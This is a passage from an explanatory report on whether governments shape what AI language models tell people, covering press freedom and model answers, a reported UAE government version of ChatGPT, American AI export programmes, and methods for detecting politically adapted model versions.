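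To see whether this holds beyond China, the team studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on newer models and found a very strong correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and people there may write more cautiously even when no official edits their work. The link between state media and models' answers is therefore best established for China, where the team could trace the texts and train a model on them.

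### A ChatGPT for the Emirates

Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was adapting ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government. It would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. An unnamed person who had worked on the version said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

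According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, the ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE but would follow Emirati law and tell users when content broke it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) publicly defends this kind of adaptation, saying that AI should respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values.

The policy of adapting models is well documented, and the government version has reasonable support from OpenAI's own officials. The claim about a political line comes from one anonymous person describing a hope, and Semafor reported that the details were still unsettled. The UAE has some leverage in such talks because it hosts OpenAI's data centre. But even if the claim is right, the UAE would be using a foreign model to influence its own officials rather than foreigners.

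### Has a government used access to influence foreign readers?

None of the American, Russian, Chinese or Emirati measures described so far is a documented case of a government granting or withholding a model abroad to shape what foreigners read. The US government cited security as its reason for the June 2026 order. The Pravda network tries to influence models that others supply, so it does not control access to them.

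American promotion of AI abroad comes closest to an attempt to steer what models say. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a programme that helps foreign governments build AI systems "in coordination with the U.S. government" and is "rooted in democratic values". Trump's remark about what other countries want from AI also suggests that he expects American models to carry certain values abroad. But neither shows that Washington chose a customer because of what a model would tell that country's people. The programme's first partner was the UAE, an absolute monarchy that restricts speech.

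Withholding a model also seems a poor way to influence readers, because it removes whatever influence the model had. It would make sense only if the remaining models suited the government better. A government that wants to influence readers would do better to offer its model cheaply or have the exported version adapted.

The most convincing evidence would be a contract, licence or other document that made access depend on how a model treats a political subject. Officials or employees might also describe such a condition. Without either, researchers could look for a pattern that security and commerce do not explain. For example, a government might cut off a country shortly before its election while continuing to serve countries that pose a greater security risk.

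An adapted model would be easier to detect than a politically motivated refusal. Researchers could ask the domestic and exported versions the same questions in the same language and compare the answers. They would need to ask each version about 430 different questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in slanted answers from 5 to 10 per cent. They would also have to repeat the test over time, because hosted models change.

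Even a clear difference between versions of a model would not show who asked for it. A company may adapt a model to please customers or obey local law without instruction from its own government. The American procurement memo lets agencies ask suppliers what they changed to comply with foreign governments' rules, but it does not cover changes made for foreign customers at the US government's request.
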